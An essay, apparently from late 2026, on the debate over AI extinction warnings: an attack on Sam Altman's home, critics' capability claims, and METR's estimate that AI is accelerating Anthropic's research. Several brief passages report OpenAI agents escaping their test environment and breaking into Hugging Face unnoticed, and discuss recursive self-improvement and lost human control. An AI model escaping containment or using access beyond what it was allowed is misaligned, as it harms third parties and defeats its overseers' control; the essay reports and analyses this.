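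California prosecutors added charges including attempted murder, which could carry a life sentence. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His writings warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings cited in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (Associated Press, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026), a report from a hearing on 8 July. The judge there set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

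If the allegations are true, the attacker cited extinction warnings as his reason. He might still have been violent without them. People in a psychotic crisis often form delusions from ideas in the culture around them, and a jury may never need to decide what part the warnings played.

### Does apocalyptic language breed violence?

Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that apocalyptic rhetoric can contribute to violence. She argues that people who expect the end of the world will tolerate more risk and support more extreme acts to prevent it, and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and Theodore Kaczynski, who spent nearly twenty years mailing bombs to people he associated with modern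 technology. She also cites the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths, whose leader saw AI as a threat and accepted violence as a way to stop it.

Apocalyptic belief could plausibly lead to violence, since someone who is certain that a company will kill eight billion people can convince himself that nearly anything is justified. But Abrams picks movements that turned violent, so her examples don't show how often this happens. It seems to be rare. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans, or around 100 million adults, thought they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have attacked anybody.

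She wants AI leaders to stay open about risks but to base what they say on "facts and not fear". This advice works for exaggeration but is less help to someone like Hubinger, who sincerely thinks the chance of extinction exceeds 10 percent, because even a calm statement of that view would not reassure a listener. Such a person can state the uncertainty every time and say what lawful action would help. The catastrophe scenarios mostly do this less well than the people who write them, because a story with a villain and a deadline has little room for uncertainty or advice on lawful action.

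Others were quicker to assign blame, and Wright (2026) collected their reactions in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Altman wrote about "the power of words and narratives" and complained of a recent *New Yorker* article about him, though that article was about his honesty, not extinction. Wright replies that angry people also notice when money blocks the normal ways of being heard. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political group that fights AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright admits that he is speculating, and so is everyone else who has explained the attack.

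Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, described two extremes. He said one group promises that everybody will soon be painting watercolours in beachside homes, while the other, "the doomers", has a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said that such ideas "do have consequences" and concluded, in line with his employer's interests, that the industry ought to explain AI's benefits better.

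The people he means mostly want humanity to survive, so it is hard to say they take a dark view of it. His complaint also applies to his own employer. According to Gizmodo, Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Altman signed the extinction statement eight years later.

People can also become violent about AI without fearing extinction. Angelo describes a shooting at the home of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre. The councilman said somebody fired 13 bullets into the house and left a "no data centers" sign. It would be unreasonable to blame the shooting on scholars who study how data centres affect towns, and the same standard should apply to Yudkowsky.

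Risk groups condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejects all violence and intimidation. According to the statement, the suspect had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups say he was never a member.

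Some individuals gave practical reasons too. Nate Soares argued that killing for a cause makes leaders feel like cowards if they then support that cause. The researcher David Krueger argued that terrorism would discredit the movement and justify a crackdown on dissent. Both are probably right, but PauseAI's flat moral rule is safer to teach, because a desperate person can persuade himself that his own attack will be the one that works.

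Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the collection of ways everyone might die, conceded more than the rest. According to The AI Daily Brief, he argued in April that activism by non-experts now does little good, since experts are already speaking up, and that it does serious harm by prompting violent outbreaks. Five months later, Coxon's posts reached an audience that no expert had reached.

### Are people frightened?

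Fear is a harm even when nobody acts on it, but neither Abrams nor Angelo gives good evidence that it is widespread. Abrams cites no survey of anxiety about AI. The NBC News poll in Angelo's article found that 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively, but a person can dislike a technology without being anxious about it. Angelo also takes online comments on the attack, such as "He's not scared enough", as signs of widespread fear. The comments seem to express hatred of Altman more than fear, and the people who post them are not a representative sample of the public.

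In polls mentioned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, generally because of automation at work or damage to human relationships. This suggests that extinction is not their main worry. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest to testing the stories themselves, but the researchers asked how likely and how serious various harms were, and a reader can rate a catastrophe as more likely while feeling calm.

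So there is no survey evidence here on whether extinction stories make people anxious. The September alarm was a good chance to find out. A polling firm that regularly gives the same people a standard anxiety questionnaire could compare their answers from before and after Coxon's posts, and see whether those who had read the posts changed more than those who hadn't.

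## Has the critics' own account kept up with what AI can do?

Critics often complain that nobody can check a forecast of extinction. Many of their own claims are easier to check because they describe what AI could or couldn't do at the time of writing. AI has changed enough since early 2025 to seriously test several of them.

### What the critics said, and when

In *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, Bender and Hanna counted AI that does science among the industry's empty promises. Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, quotes their line "We're told that AI is on the verge of doing science for us". Their examples are a cure for cancer and a solution to global warming.

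AI has delivered neither of those. But in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anyone who had dismissed AI research as hype would have been badly unprepared for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the proof first took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. He adds that more proofs have followed quickly, some from Google.

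Rehak (2025) made stronger claims in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a paper for a computing conference in June 2025. He wrote that all existing AI, including language models, "undoubtedly" works only in the domain its makers designed it for. In his view, language models imitate the form of their training text, and "nothing else is possible with this technology". He also held that truth is not a relevant criterion for their output and cannot easily become one.

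That last claim was out of date when he made it, since developers were already rewarding models for answers that a computer could confirm. A proof checker makes truth a strict criterion, because it rejects any proof with a false step. Rehak's example of a narrow system, a chess program that can't generate images, is a poor model for Claude. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company was merging into its products and tools. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas METR's figure for early 2025, at 80 percent success, was about 15 minutes. Rehak could reply that proofs and programs both belong to the domain of text, but then calling a system domain-specific implies almost no limit on what it can do.

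The claims in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) are the easiest to tie to a specific date. On 30 November 2025, El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, counted "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described sixty years earlier. He wrote that no system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, that no leading model had invented a new kind of AI design, and that nothing suggested progress was self-reinforcing.

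His statement about autonomous self-improvement still holds. Anthropic would gain more than most from denying it, but its *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

El Louadi's evidence was still weak. Good's explosion begins only once a machine is better than people at designing machines. Nobody had such a machine in those sixty years, so the lack of an explosion doesn't contradict Good's argument. El Louadi also offers a graph in which progress follows a smooth line, but he explains that he drew it by converting growth in computing power into performance with a published formula. That method gives a smooth line regardless of how AI actually performs. A second graph shows annual gains on an exam called MMLU falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while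 spending rose nearly fivefold. MMLU has a maximum score of 100, so a model that already scores about 90 can't gain another 16 points.

The columnist Karl Bode was blunter during the September alarm. His *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) attributes to Coxon the "documentably false" concern that software has become sentient, escaped control, is recursively self-improving and is contemplating everyone's death. Bode was right that Coxon published no evidence with his posts, but the column combines claims that need separate answers. Nobody has shown that the software is sentient, and Coxon's warning didn't require it. OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environment two months earlier. Outsiders published the best evidence so far on self-improvement six weeks after the column.

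### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's main measurement is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. It compared the score's growth since October 2025 with the growth before then.

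| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark score, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement about progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Share of the current speed-up that comes from AI | Perhaps 80% |

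The 1.4 figure complicates the headline figure. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks other factors contributed in late 2025 and that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up.

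These estimates count against El Louadi's picture of steady progress that depends on people supplying money and chips, but they don't show a machine improving itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". The estimates also don't show a feedback loop, in which faster research produces better models that repeatedly speed up the research. METR has measured one rise in speed, which could be part of such a loop or a single step up to a new steady rate.

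The public can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable.

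METR was less worried about the danger than many of its readers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

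### How far the finding stretches

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) is the most alarming of the careful readings of the report. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report and hadn't seen the redacted parts. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

In a simple version of her argument, better algorithms and more computing each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Computing still contributes one, so doubling the total to four requires three from algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by thinking and by running experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments stays the same, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of the researchers' labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

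Cotra's range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because people find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. But the squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the input. By the same steps, METR's low figure of 1.3 gives about 2.6 times the labour, and its high figure of 3 gives 25 times. Cotra writes in her subtitle that "the naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

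Whether this speedup compounds depends largely on how far thinking can replace experiments. If researchers have to test every idea on scarce chips, an AI that produces ideas ten times as fast mostly adds to the backlog of untested ideas. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks a shortage of computing might not slow the process until late, while Epoch AI replies that progress will stall if researchers can't replace computing with more thought. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding.

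Risk researchers also underestimated the pace of AI progress, though by less than the critics who saw no acceleration. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By 19 November, the "AI 2027" team had shortened its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's report, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

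### "It still doesn't understand"

Bender and Hanna answer that doing well at a task doesn't show that a system understands anything or acts on its own. Rehak gives the fullest version of this argument. He says that an agent needs its own intentions, a picture of its situation and a moment of conscious decision, whereas people set an AI system's purposes and repair it when it doesn't fulfil them.

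The critics' account of autonomy has held up fairly well. A human mathematician worked on the Riemann proof, and people at Anthropic still direct the research that AI has accelerated. Horgan admits that a driverless taxi in San Francisco impressed him greatly until he learned that people supervise the fleet remotely. But the makers of the Hugging Face agents neither requested the attack nor noticed it for days.

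In their argument about understanding, Bender and Koller predicted that an octopus that had learned only the form of language would fail when an islander needed help with something new. That prediction was about performance, and proving an unsolved problem is about as new as a task can be. Bender could say that today's systems no longer learn from the form of text alone, because developers also reward them for correct answers. That reasonably defends the 2020 argument, but it gives up the claim that the argument describes the products now on sale.

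Alternatively, "understanding" might mean something that doesn't affect performance. In that case, no proof could refute the critics, but their view couldn't support the further claim that there is nothing to fear.

### Which criticisms need weak machines?

| Criticism | If AI is highly capable |
|---|---|
| The products are too faulty to threaten anyone's control | Fails |
| Language models only imitate, so they can't do original work | Fails |
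| AI isn't speeding up its own development | Probably fails for Anthropic; less clear elsewhere |
| Nobody has shown how a machine would kill everyone | Survives, but reassures less |
| "Rogue AI" hides the people who took the decisions | Survives |
| Companies control the evidence about their own products | Survives and matters more |
| A few firms profit while other people bear the costs | Survives and matters more |

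A faulty program can do plenty of damage if somebody puts it in charge of something important, so it was never sound to infer that faulty AI is harmless. Marcus expects deaths from AI for roughly that reason. Still, the failure of the first few claims doesn't show that the extinction stories are right. A system that proves theorems may have no tendency to seize power, and Marcus's demand for a mechanism is as fair now as it was in 2025. But that demand is less reassuring than it was, because each new ability removes one of the obstacles he could have pointed to.

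METR's redactions show why evidence has become a more pressing issue. When the main dispute was about chatbots, anyone could open one and look for mistakes. The dispute is now about unreleased models and private data, and the company with the most to gain decides what the public sees. Salvaggio made this complaint on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR made a milder version of it when it said that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

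### The critics argue with one another

In February, Salvaggio (2026) urged his fellow critics to stop relying on the claim that AI doesn't work. He reasons in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that "systems that don't work would pose no threat to labor", and that if the industry were about to fail, critics could simply wait, which he calls passivity. He expects harm from software that works well enough for people to rely on it. In one of his examples, a man uses AI to write a household budgeting program that suits him and shares it, and a single mother ends up with overdraft fees because of a number hard-coded in it. In another, an agency automates its decisions on benefits, and a retiree spends weeks contesting a wrong one.

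In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio recounts that Bender told him she had at first stopped reading at his opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing." When she returned to it, she asked which systems he meant by "AI" and how he was measuring the advance "given the state of evaluations". Those were fair questions in early 2026. Companies report their own benchmark scores, and a model may have seen the test questions in training. The proof in November answers the second question without a benchmark, because there was no existing solution that could have leaked into the training data.

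Salvaggio conceded surprisingly little in his reply to her. He wrote that by "advancing" he had mostly meant better marketing and a better experience for users, and he insisted that expert criticism had never depended on the systems being useless. His description of "advancing" doesn't fit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His point about expert criticism holds for research on data workers' pay or data centres' electricity use, but not for Rehak's paper or Gebru's remark about "faulty, unreliable systems".

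Other critics haven't changed their account at all. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave on 23 November, Watters (2026) asks whether AI now works as advertised and answers, "Um no. It is not." She may be right, because the advertising promises so much. But she also says that people who warn of extinction "vastly exaggerate" what AI can do, and admits that she mostly doesn't keep up because she is trying to stay offline. That admission is honest, but it is a reason not to rely on her judgment of what AI can do.

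Her main argument is better and doesn't depend on any of this. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped automation in American factories after World War II. She argues that calling a technology "normal" makes its path look like simple progress and hides the people who chose it.

### Capable AI without a sudden catastrophe

Watters was answering Narayanan and Kapoor, who have arguably kept up best of the critics. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why they expect even a technology as important as electricity to change society slowly. Engineers invent a method, firms build products with it, and then workers, managers and regulators have to adapt to those products, and each stage takes time. Factories needed decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and a better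 motor wouldn't have shortened that much.

Their thesis therefore doesn't depend on whether laboratory results are impressive or disappointing. GPT-5 let many people down in the summer of 2025, and the disappointment won some readers over to the thesis. Few people in this dispute turn away such support, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told these readers that they possibly didn't understand the thesis.

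By July 2026, Narayanan was stating the thesis with a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI to the industrial revolution.

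METR's report, four months later, is about the exception Narayanan named. It doesn't refute him, because one company's faster progress on benchmarks isn't yet a discontinuity in the wider world. But because his theory could stop holding, it needs a warning sign that people can agree on beforehand. He could say, for example, how many years of doubled or tripled progress would change his mind, or what share of the research AI would have to do without people.

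The theory also works better for jobs than for extinction. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system, and that delay limits how much the system can help patients or affect nurses' wages. But slow adoption doesn't protect people from systems that act without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though Hugging Face hadn't adopted them.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole disagreement comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and that those who doubt it now have the burden of proof. The second half of that is reasonable after this year. The first half leaves out time. Two people can agree that AI will one day do every job and still disagree about whether society gets three years or forty to prepare, and most of what a government can do depends on the answer.

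Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", would probably think all of them are studying the wrong thing. In 2024 he complained that scholars who care about injustice keep studying new technologies that barely exist. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, by the education researcher Neil Selwyn, summarises Vinsel's advice to begin with people who are suffering and only then ask which technologies are involved. Vinsel's model is Julia Ticona, who looked for low-paid workers in phone shops and petrol stations and learned how their phones fitted into insecure jobs. Selwyn applies the advice to his own field, where scholars attack headbands that read pupils' brainwaves although hardly any schools use them.

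The advice is good for finding present harms, but it has become less reliable as a rule for what to ignore. Selwyn gives facial recognition as an example of the emerging technologies that attract critics too early, but it had already led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams four years before Vinsel's essay. Scholars who wait for harm to appear will be late to study any technology that spreads quickly, and they can't study a danger of extinction that way at all.

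### Three rules and one headline

Critics who disagree about what AI can do want much the same from the people who write about it. Salvaggio wants reporters to name the company and the decision. Told his way, the "rogue AI" of July becomes a company that gave its models 898 hacking puzzles, of which no model had ever solved 198, and left them a route to the internet through a server for downloading software. Marcus wants anyone who predicts a catastrophe to explain how it would happen. Bode wants to know who gains and who pays, and complains that reporters on the September story ignored the dismissal of federal cybersecurity staff and the climate goals that technology companies had dropped. (He also wanted them to ask Coxon how he had voted, which would have told readers little about whether he was right.)

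On 5 November the Associated Press covered METR's findings, and Scripps News ran the story as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The headline does well by Salvaggio's rule because it names Anthropic and presents the company, not the software, as responsible for the acceleration. It is less clear about the decision behind the acceleration, which was to hand more and more of the research to Claude. Without that explanation, a reader might suppose that Anthropic had hired more people or bought more chips. The headline doesn't mention money, although the company was two weeks away from selling shares to the public.

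An editor who followed all three rules might have written "Anthropic speeds up by giving research to its own AI, reviewers estimate before share sale". That is more informative, but it could still mislead because none of the rules covers uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, covered only well-specified tasks, and rested mainly on evidence the public can't see. Readers can learn from "reportedly" that the claim is second-hand, but not how uncertain it is. Reporters also need a rule to say what somebody measured and how far off it could be.

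Critics could use that rule as well. Anthropic didn't pay for METR's assessment, but Salvaggio calls it "commissioned by Anthropic", which many readers will take to mean that it did. An editor applying the rule would also have asked Bode for evidence to support the phrase "documentably false".
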